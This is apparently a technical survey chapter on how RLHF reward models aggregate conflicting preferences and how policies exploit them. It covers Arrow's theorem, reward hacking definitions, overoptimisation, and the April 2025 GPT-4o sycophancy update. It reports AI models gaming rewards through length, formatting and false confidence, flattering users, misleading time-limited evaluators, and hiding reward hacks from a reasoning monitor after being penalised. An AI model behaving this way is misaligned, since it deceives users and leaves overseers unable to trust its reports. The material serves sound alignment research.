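Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that every rule for combining rankings has some defect of this kind. As *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) states the theorem, no rule for two or more people and three or more alternatives can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a ranking whatever rankings the individuals hold.
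- If everyone prefers one alternative to another, so does the combined ranking.
- The combined order of two alternatives depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No individual is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

With unrestricted scores, the Bradley–Terry fit breaks the third condition, since adding C reversed the order of A and B. Majority voting on each pair meets the third condition but breaks the first, because the majorities can form a cycle. Majority voting can still give a ranking for some datasets without contradicting Arrow's theorem. In the 55/45 example, the ranking is A, B, C. In 1966, Amartya Sen published a condition that guarantees majority votes will form a ranking. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) discusses this condition as a way around the theorem for benchmarks that rank AI models on several metrics.

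*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward learning against two conditions. Pareto optimality, Arrow's second condition, requires the scores to follow unanimous preferences. Pairwise majority consistency requires them to follow the majority's ranking whenever one exists and the reward model can express it. The 55/45 example already violates pairwise majority consistency. Unrestricted scores satisfy Pareto optimality, but Ge and colleagues proved that both conditions can fail when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, even when every annotator's complete ranking is known.

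The table adapts their example. Group 1, with 60% of the annotators, likes both features equally, and group 2 wants as little of feature 1 as possible.

| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.27 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.003 |

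The groups disagree about P, Q and R, and the best fit to their choices gives feature 1 a weight of about 0.27 and feature 2 almost none. Both groups prefer S, a near-copy of R, to R itself, but S scores lower because it has slightly less of feature 1. The unanimous vote for S over R barely affects the weights because the two responses have such similar features. The full example also includes near-copies of P and Q, which keep the comparisons balanced.

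A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that Pareto optimality can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network with one hidden layer and limits on its parameters. It also shows that a weighted-sum reward satisfies Pareto optimality, under some further assumptions, if the feature differences between compared responses have equal length and are spread evenly across all directions. Even then, majority consistency can fail. Real comparisons won't be that even, but developers could get closer by selecting or reweighting pairs.

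Ge and colleagues propose replacing the loss with a version of Copeland's rule that never overrides a unanimous preference. This rule satisfies both conditions, but they stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not aim to outperform existing methods. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm that produced fewer violations than the standard linear fit on both synthetic and real preferences. These proofs do not show how often a large reward model overrides a unanimous preference. Large groups of annotators seldom agree unanimously, and developers often train the features along with the score.

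### When the reward model merges responses

Arrow's theorem applies only when there are at least three alternatives, and a reward model may distinguish fewer alternatives than people do. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) observe in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that most analyses of RLHF as voting assume a fixed list of responses. But a reward model works from a learned representation, the list of features it uses to compute the score. Two responses with identical features must get the same score, so the model treats them as one alternative.

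In the 55/45 example, a representation that can't distinguish B from C merges them, leaving two alternatives. A beats the merged one 55% of the time, so A comes first, as it did when C was missing from the data. With only two alternatives, majority voting satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions, so the impossibility no longer applies. But B and C get the same score, even though every annotator prefers B to C.

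Dong and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle, and each beats the next in two-thirds of comparisons. If the representation separates all three, no scores can fit the data. If it merges two of them, one member of the pair beats the third response two-thirds of the time and the other beats it one-third of the time. These rates average to one half, and the cycle disappears.

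They prove that a reward model's loss, beyond the minimum that comes from unpredictable choices, splits into two parts:

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss comes from merging responses that people treat differently, and the agreement cost comes from preferences that no single score can fit. A finer representation lowers the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost by exposing more preference cycles. In experiments on joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgments of chatbot dialogues, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the representation gained dimensions. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

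The trade-off is weaker than this result suggests. In the cycle example, the best scores give an excess loss of about 0.057 nats per comparison whether all the responses are separate or two are merged. Merging only changes the loss from all agreement cost to all embedding loss, so it hides the disagreement from the reward model without resolving it. More generally, a finer representation that keeps every distinction of a coarser one can reproduce any scores the coarser one allowed, so the lowest possible loss can't rise. Any increase in the measured total must therefore come from imperfect fitting, perhaps because of limited data or incomplete optimisation.

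### One person with several criteria

The same results apply to a single annotator with several criteria. Suppose the annotator ranks responses A > B > C on helpfulness and B > C > A on honesty, and judges 55% of comparisons by helpfulness and the rest by honesty. The data are the same as before, so B again scores highest. If helpfulness accounts for more than two-thirds of the comparisons, A overtakes B. The developer therefore sets the trade-off between helpfulness and honesty, perhaps without realising it, by choosing how many comparisons of each kind to collect.

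Hollender and Kraiczy likewise treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as voters. If Pareto optimality fails in this setting, a response can be less helpful and more toxic than another and still score higher. They consider this setting more realistic than one with many people, because unanimity on a comparison is more common among a few principles than among a large group of annotators.

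Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the effect of mixing criteria in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They trained reward models on each set and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, the harmlessness model for 3.7%, and the combined model for 25.1%. The harmlessness model predicted which response people found more helpful with 49.5% accuracy, no better than guessing, compared with 72.6% for the helpfulness model and 68.2% for the combined one. The mix of data determined how the combined model traded helpfulness against harmlessness, since nobody specified how much harm to accept for a more helpful answer.

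*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) estimates the weights that a reward model learned from the same dataset. GPT-4 Turbo labeled the text for 19 features, and a regression estimated how each feature affected the score. The paper compares an earlier version of the model, trained on three other datasets, with a later one trained on those three and Anthropic's data. In the earlier version, harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than harmful text with the other features held equal. In the later version, it scored 2.09 points higher, while the bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The later version still scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo's labels also often disagreed with the human choice in those pairs, so some of the errors may reflect ambiguous or noisy data.

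### Whether to average

A developer who deploys one model for everyone has to compromise between different groups' preferences. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a mathematical argument for averaging. Comparisons determine each group's rewards only up to an arbitrary constant, and a weighted sum is the only kind of combination for which the best policy never depends on those constants. But this argument supports averaging the rewards of separate groups. Fitting one score to pooled comparisons generally gives a different result, because the combined population need not follow the Bradley–Terry formula even if every group does.

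*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) presents a proof that a single reward can't align a model with sufficiently diverse groups, and an example in which the trained policy fits the majority's preferences but not the minority's. (The 55/45 example shows that a single reward can also fail to favour the majority's first choice.) Instead of averaging, the paper proposes fitting a separate reward for each group and training the policy to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. The arbitrary constant in each group's reward then matters, because adding ten points to one group's scores can change which group counts as worst off. Developers therefore have to choose a common zero point, which the comparisons don't supply.

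They also need to know which annotators belong to which group. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more responses are needed. Halpern and colleagues describe a more hopeful result, in which two comparisons from each annotator are enough under certain assumptions about how preferences relate to features.

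Siththaranjan and colleagues' alternative, distributional preference learning, needs no group labels. The reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each response, and a wide range indicates that hidden context matters. In one version, the text explained a 0.89 share of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The lower share revealed that the combined data mixed two criteria, even though the model was given no labels for them.

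Siththaranjan and colleagues propose using the prediction in training by scoring each response near the bottom of its predicted range, which penalises answers that are helpful but harmful. With this rule, the harmful answer scored higher on 20.3% or 13.4% of jailbreak prompts, depending on the version of the model, and helpfulness accuracy was about 66%. When the same models used the average score instead, those shares were 30.5% and 32.1%, both worse than the ordinary combined model, so the improvement came from the cautious scoring rule. The researchers tested only the reward models' scores and did not train a policy on them.

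*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to extract many scores from ordinary comparisons. For each pair, the method subtracts the features of the rejected response from those of the chosen one. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these differences vary most. Each direction becomes a reward head, a separate set of weights for the last layer, and together the heads form a Decomposed Reward Model. According to the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), the first head matches the majority's preferences, while others specialise in particular qualities.

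For a new user, the method weights the heads by how well each predicts a few of that person's choices. Luo and colleagues tested this on preferences for five qualities, including humour and scientific rigour, with five example comparisons for each. With a reward model based on the small Gemma-2B, accuracy rose from 71.4% for a single head to 90.0% for the weighted heads. With one based on Llama 3 8B, it rose from 84.4% to 93.1%. However, randomly generated heads, weighted in the same way, reached 84.8% with Gemma and 87.5% with Llama, so much of the gain with Gemma came from having many heads to choose from, whatever they measured. Luo and colleagues did not manually check what each head rewards, and they warn that some could capture harmful preferences.

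Adapting to individuals avoids some compromises between people, but Halpern and colleagues note that it risks narrowing what users see and reinforcing their existing views. Nash learning keeps one policy for everyone and does not necessarily serve minorities better. In the 55/45 example it would always give A, because A beats both alternatives, even though 45% of annotators rank A last. One could also fit several rewards that together reproduce the split in opinion, then either show users more than one answer or pick a reward at random each time. Each user would then sometimes get an answer that suits other people better.

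## How a policy exploits the trade-offs inside the score

Training rewards a policy for exploiting whatever compromises the score contains. In 2022, Anthropic gave an example in which a polished but misleading answer about US elections scored higher than an honest "I don't know". Training on such scores pushes a policy towards the misleading answer. How to fix this depends on why that answer scored higher.

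### Trade-offs, wrong weights and reward hacking

People would accept some losses in quality in exchange for gains elsewhere. Someone who asks for a bedtime story about whales probably wants charm more than exact figures, so a policy that gives up a little precision for a lot of charm serves that person well. A fair test is whether people would still choose the response if they knew its faults.

A different problem arises when the score gives the wrong weights to things people value. People may value both polish and accuracy, but the score may reward polish too much, perhaps because the developer collected too many comparisons in which polish decided the choice. The policy then makes its answers more polished, which people want, but gives up too much accuracy to do so.

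In reward hacking, the policy exploits a feature that has little or no value of its own. If the confident answers in the comparison data were usually correct, a reward model can predict people's choices by rewarding confidence. The policy can then raise its score by sounding confident when it is wrong. Once training selects for confidence, it is no longer a good sign of accuracy.

The Anthropic example is not a trade-off people would endorse, since few would choose to be misled about an election. It fits either of the other explanations. Annotators may have disliked unhelpful answers so much that "I don't know" lost too many points, or the reward model may have rewarded polish because polished answers had usually been accurate. Reweighting the comparisons could fix the first problem, but the second requires new comparisons in which the more polished answer is less accurate.

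### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It involves two rewards: the proxy reward, which is the learned score that training raises, and the gold reward, which stands for what people really want. The pair is hackable if the two rewards put some policies π and π′ in opposite orders:

proxy(π) < proxy(π′) and gold(π) > gold(π′)

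Each term is the policy's average reward. A move from π to π′ would raise the proxy reward and lower the gold reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values each clean room equally. If the proxy reward counts the attic and bedroom, it never ranks two cleaning plans in the opposite order from the owner. If it counts only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning only the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the latter.

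Unlike the robot, which has only eight plans to choose from, a language model can mix its responses in any proportions, which makes hackability almost unavoidable. Suppose response X scores highest and response Z lowest on both rewards, while response Y lies 70% of the way from Z to X on the proxy reward but only 30% of the way on the gold reward. A policy that gives X and Z half the time each averages 50% on both. A policy that always gives Y therefore scores higher than this mixture on the proxy reward and lower on the gold reward. To avoid such reversals, every response would have to lie the same fraction of the way from Z to X on both rewards, which would make the two identical apart from their zero point and unit.

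Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result, except in the trivial case where the reward is the same for every policy. The result holds even among only those policies that come close to the maximum proxy reward. By this standard every imperfect reward model is hackable, even one whose only fault is a weight of 0.5 where people would want 0.6. They concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking in practice. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

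*Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a fall in gold reward as reward hacking only if the proxy reward correlates with the gold reward in the first place. Training a policy on the gold reward with its sign reversed would lower the gold reward, but it would be odd to call this reward hacking because the reversed score was never a reasonable proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) formally defines a correlated proxy as hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less gold reward than a reference policy, such as the one from which training started. A proxy with slightly wrong weights would usually not be hackable by this definition, since people would still end up better off than under the reference policy.

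### Why cheap qualities move first

A simple model of training predicts which qualities will suffer, which neither definition does. The model penalizes changes to the policy, measured by KL divergence from the starting policy.

Suppose each response has measurable attributes, such as correctness and style, and that the starting policy's responses to a prompt follow a joint bell curve (a multivariate normal distribution). Its covariance matrix, Σ, records how much each attribute varies and how the attributes vary together. The score is a weighted sum of the attributes, w·a. If training shifts the average response by d and leaves the spread alone, the cost in nats is

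KL = ½ dᵀΣ⁻¹d

Raising the mean of a normally distributed attribute by d requires a KL divergence of d²/(2σ²) from the starting policy, where σ is the attribute's standard deviation under that policy. Raising correctness by 3 points requires 4.5 nats if its standard deviation is 1, while raising style by 3 points requires only 0.5 nats if its standard deviation is 3. Changing style takes less divergence because the policy already produces responses in many styles, so training only has to make some of them more common.

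With a budget of K nats, the best shift is the one that raises w·d the most. At that point the slope of the score must be proportional to the slope of the cost, so w = λΣ⁻¹d for some number λ, and therefore d = Σw/λ. Putting this back into the budget gives 1/λ = √(2K/wᵀΣw), and so

d = Σw · √(2K / wᵀΣw)

When r is a weighted sum of normally distributed attributes, the e^(r/β) factor that maximises the penalised reward shifts the mean by Σw/β and leaves the covariance unchanged, so λ is the KL coefficient β. Changing the covariance as well would not increase the penalised reward.

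Take equal weights of 0.5, standard deviations of 1 for correctness and 3 for style, a correlation of −0.5 between them, and K = 5. The covariance is −0.5 × 1 × 3 = −1.5, which gives:

- Correctness entry of Σw: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1.5) = −0.25
- Style entry of Σw: 0.5 × (−1.5) + 0.5 × 9 = 3.75
- wᵀΣw: 0.5 × (−0.25) + 0.5 × 3.75 = 1.75
- Multiplier: √(10 / 1.75) ≈ 2.39

Style rises by about 9.0 and correctness falls by about 0.6, even though the score weights them equally. The total score rises by about 4.2. The table shows how the result changes with the weights and the correlation.

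| Weight on correctness | Weight on style | Correlation | Change in correctness | Change in style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +2.2 | +9.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +1.0 | +9.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.6 | +9.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0 | +8.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.5 | +3.0 | −1.8 |

If the attributes are uncorrelated, each moves in proportion to its weight times its variance, so style moves nine times as far as correctness. A positive weight on correctness doesn't guarantee that correctness will improve if the two are negatively correlated. With a correlation of −0.5, that weight has to exceed 0.6.

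Whether the fall of 0.6 in correctness is a loss depends on what people want. People who value a point of correctness and a point of style equally gain 4.2, the most any policy could give them within the budget, and would accept the lower correctness. Someone whose true weights are 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for style gains only about 0.4 from the same policy, but would have gained 2.5 from a policy trained on a score with those weights. Anyone who values correctness more than fifteen times as much as style is worse off than before training.

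In the model behind these figures, people's gain equals the best gain possible within the budget, multiplied by the correlation, across the starting policy's responses, between the score and what people value. A score with a positive correlation, however weak, therefore never leaves people worse off, whatever the budget. Hacking in the sense of *Correlated Proxies* requires the relationship between score and quality to change as the policy moves. Such a change is likely in practice. A style score nine points above average is three standard deviations out, and only about one in 740 of the starting policy's responses would exceed it, so the reward model's training data contains few human judgments of such text. A change in this relationship can also make quality rise at first and fall later in training.

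Real attributes don't follow bell curves, and correctness has a maximum, so the calculation is a better guide to which direction a policy will move than to how far.

### Qualities left out of the reward

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when attributes compete for a limited resource and the reward covers only some of them. It assumes that people want more of every attribute, and that once the resource is used up, increasing one attribute means reducing another.

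If optimisation settles on a final state, each attribute missing from the reward ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the optimiser could get a higher score by lowering the missing attribute a little further to raise one that the reward covers. This may be harmless if the lowest value is tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove when serious harm is certain. If no attribute can rise or fall without limit while overall utility stays above a fixed level, then optimisation will end below any chosen level of utility, however low, provided a missing attribute can fall far enough.

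They illustrate this with a content feed whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall utility is the sum of the four values, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose no value can fall below zero, and the reward covers only revenue and engagement quality. The feed starts with values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, which give a utility of 16. Optimisation might pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, where utility peaks at 20, but it ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where utility is 14.1.

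In a chatbot's response, the limited resource could be length or the reader's attention, since every sentence of reassurance takes up room that a caveat could have used. But correctness and politeness don't always compete for space, and developers stop RLHF long before it reaches the maximum reward. The theorem is a warning about unlimited optimisation and doesn't predict the outcome of a typical training run. Developers using RLHF also don't choose a list of attributes to leave out. Human comparisons can reflect any quality that annotators notice, so the missing qualities tend to be those annotators can't easily check.

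The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that reward hacking results from compressing many human aims into a simple score and then optimising hard against it, while policies and evaluators adapt to each other's weaknesses. Under a compressed score, a valid proof and a fabricated argument may earn the same reward, and the fabrication is often easier to produce.

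Compressing preferences into one score causes problems where it merges or misorders responses that people would tell apart if they had the facts. The hypothesis is too broad if it attributes these problems to the use of a single number, because a score that ranked all policies exactly as people would is also a single number, and no policy could hack it. Separate scores for accuracy and helpfulness would have the same weakness if the accuracy score rewarded confidence.

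### Length and formatting

Length is one of the simplest features to exploit. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three kinds of comparisons. The average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, a dataset of human judgments of answers to open-ended questions; from 203 to 257 on StackExchange answers ranked by upvotes; and from 59 to 94 on synthetic dialogues.

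To find out how much of the higher reward came from length, they sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Improvements within bins accounted for 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on the dialogues and 53% on StackExchange. The rest came from the shift to longer responses. The 2% figure is unreliable because the WebGPT responses from before and after training hardly overlapped in length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was still only 15%.

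The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The table shows how often a panel of language models imitating human annotators preferred the resulting responses to those of the starting policy.

| Comparisons | Trained on learned reward | Trained on length only | Longest of 8 samples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
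| StackExchange | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Dialogues | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The judges may have favoured length themselves, but the last column suggests that this wasn't the whole explanation. On WebGPT and the dialogues, length-only training produced shorter responses than picking the longest of eight samples, yet those responses won more often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its responses by making them more descriptive. If so, some of the extra length was useful. The more damaging finding is that the reward models had learned so little besides length that a formula for length could replace them.

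Part of this was avoidable. Under ordinary reward models, scores correlated with length at between 0.55 and 0.72. Balancing the WebGPT comparisons by length removed the correlation but cut accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. A form of data augmentation reduced the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.43 without losing accuracy. Changing only the PPO stage was less successful. Compared with standard PPO, these changes often shortened responses but always lowered the reward, and the responses were still longer than before training.

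A policy can exploit a preference for formatting in a similar way. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reported that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models of the time all favoured lists, links, bold text and emojis. In its experiments, biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data gave the reward model a marked preference for the format they favoured. A list can make an answer easier to read, so the preference isn't wholly mistaken. But a policy hacks the reward when it uses a list to raise the score of an answer that has no separate items to list.

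### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, or seeking approval in ways people don't want, is harder to classify, because agreeing with someone who is right is correct. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for it in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses for 23 features, then used a regression on those features to predict which response people had chosen. The regression was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful responses.

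The researchers next wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, and scored possible replies with the reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic model released in 2023. The reward model scored a sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the sycophantic replies, which were the best of 4,096 samples according to another reward model, while the corrections gave no explanation. The sycophantic replies usually scored lower than corrections that explained the error, but for the hardest misconceptions they still scored higher 45% of the time.

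Stronger optimisation had mixed effects. Using the Claude 2 reward model to choose the best of up to 32 responses made the policy less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, the policy repeated the poem mistakes more often and showed a stronger tendency to praise an argument more when the user liked it. A possible reason, according to the covariance model, is that the direction of change depends on which other rewarded features accompany agreement in a particular policy's responses. The same score can therefore make one policy agree with users more and another agree less.

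Sharma and colleagues also tested a policy instructed to be sycophantic, again picking the best of 4,096 responses. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model selected a sycophantic response about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal scorer that always preferred truthful responses. The reward model therefore often selected a sycophantic response when a truthful one was available.

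More recent measurements suggest that people's preference for agreement is weaker than commonly believed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how far responses in three sets of human comparisons validated the user, and assessed whether the user's claim deserved validation. In Anthropic's data, people preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries.

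Much of the preference was for agreement with valid claims. For valid factual claims, the gap was over 14 points in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The same kind of response can therefore be rewarded or penalized depending on who annotates and what the developer asks them to judge. A reward model may also fail to learn to distinguish valid claims from invalid ones. If most claims in its data are valid, it could learn to reward agreement in general.

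Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a common substitute for a trained reward model, in which a language model scores responses against a written rubric. They did not train reward models on these comparisons. They picked 20 appealing values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, such as empathy and supportiveness, and had Claude Opus write the rubrics without any mention of sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

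They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with GRPO. After 1,000 steps, models whose rubric emphasised one of the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models whose rubric emphasised its opposite and 37.9% under a neutral judge. The gap between the first two groups grew throughout training, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250 and 3.0 at the end. The effect is small and came from a deliberate search for troublesome values; 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. But the rubrics show how wrong weights can arise without any annotator error, because the judge applied the trade-off stated in the rubric, which was a bad one.

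### Errors that evaluators miss

A reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly would still reward errors that people overlook. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by giving people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers to reading-comprehension and programming tasks were correct. After RLHF, the model convinced people more often but did not get more answers right. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading task and 18.3% on programming.

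The time limit matters, because people with more time would catch more errors. Still, annotators who produce training data also work quickly, and their judgments determine the score. In the covariance model, the weight on correctness is a weight on apparent correctness. If some responses look right without being right, and the policy can produce them more easily than correct ones, training will favour them. Collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't help, since they would contain the same mistakes. Sharma and colleagues found a related limit when they asked crowdworkers without internet access to choose between corrections with explanations and sycophantic replies. The workers usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

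A penalty can also change what a model writes about hacking without reducing the hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

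### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known sycophancy problem arose from a combination of several rewards. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

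OpenAI published two accounts of the update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the "overly supportive but disingenuous" responses to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gives details of the training. OpenAI scores responses with a set of reward signals, whose relative weights shape the final model. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and it changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

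In the covariance model, adding a reasonable signal can reverse training's effect on an attribute. Suppose the attributes are frankness and agreeableness, with the same standard deviations, correlation and budget as correctness and style in the earlier example. If the primary signal gives frankness a weight of 0.7 and agreeableness 0.3, frankness rises by 1.0 and agreeableness by 6.4. If this signal is averaged with a second one that rewards only agreeableness, frankness falls by 1.1 and agreeableness rises by 9.4. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI has not published its weights. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not report how the model would have behaved without the thumbs signal, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed to the problem.

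The tests before release did little to reveal the problem. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

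The user trials were a weak check because they relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had added to the reward. If training had exploited a flaw in those ratings, the exploit would also have raised the trial results. Nor do good ratings show that users endorsed the extra agreeableness as a trade-off, because a thumbs-up records a reaction to a single response, often from someone who can't yet know whether the advice was good. OpenAI said it would revise its feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, and would treat sycophancy and other behaviour problems as reasons to block a release even when user trials look good.

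## Overoptimisation: the score rises while quality falls

Training against a flawed score can improve a policy for a while and then make it worse. Overoptimisation is the later stage, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. Reward hacking often causes this decline in the policy's average quality, but hacking is a way of raising the score and can show up in a single response. A policy that pads its answers from the start of training is hacking its reward, but it isn't overoptimised as long as its other improvements outweigh the padding.

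Stiennon and colleagues observed this turning point with human judges in 2020. They trained several summarisation policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Policies that had moved a little from the starting model did better than it did. Those that had moved further did worse, although the reward model predicted continued improvement, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. The same problem occurred with ROUGE, an older metric that isn't learned and counts word overlap with a reference summary. When the team selected summaries by ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level.

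### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Overoptimisation is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. In its popular form, the law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

- Regressional: a high score reflects both real quality and lucky error, so the responses that training selects are worse than their scores suggest.
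- Extremal: training pushes the policy towards unusual responses, where the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Longer answers may have been better across the range that annotators saw, but not beyond it.
- Causal: the score rewards something that accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but making an answer longer doesn't make it informative.
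- Adversarial: an agent with a different goal exploits the measure deliberately, as a policy might if it understood how its reward model worked.

Several of these can operate at once. Any imperfect score has regressional error, but on its own this error is the least harmful.

### Why random error alone cannot reverse the gains

Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus a random error. Quality and error are independent, both follow bell curves, and both average zero. The expected quality of a response with score s is then

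expected quality = s × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of quality and E the variance of the error. If the two variances are equal, a response that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. If the error has three times the variance of quality, the figure is 1. The fraction is always positive, so a higher score always means higher expected quality, however noisy the score.

The same holds during training in the covariance model described earlier. With a budget of 8 nats and variances of 1 for both quality and error, the score would rise by about 5.7 points and quality by about 2.8. With a perfect score, quality would rise by 4.0. The error makes the improvement look twice as large as it is, but more training still improves quality.

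In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove the formula for normally distributed errors and show that it holds approximately for small errors with a fixed bound. They conclude that a fall in gold reward must come from an error distribution that violates these assumptions or from another kind of Goodhart effect.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the error is independent of quality. Without it, quality can fall as the score rises, even if the error averages zero at every level of quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The score is exact for responses more than one standard deviation from average. For the ordinary responses in between, it has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Responses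 that score above 1 have an average quality of about 0.74, but those that score above 4 average only 0.32, because nearly all of them are ordinary responses with a large positive error. A reward model could behave like this if it scored very good and very bad responses precisely but the rest erratically.

### The founding measurement

Tracing the whole curve of gold reward would have taken far more human labels than Gao, Schulman and Hilton could afford, so they used a reward model in place of people. This gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model built for InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised policies against each proxy with best-of-n or PPO and scored the results with the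 gold model. They set the starting policy's average reward to zero and measured gold reward in standard deviations.

To put all the results on one scale, they used the distance d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n they calculated it with the formula

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

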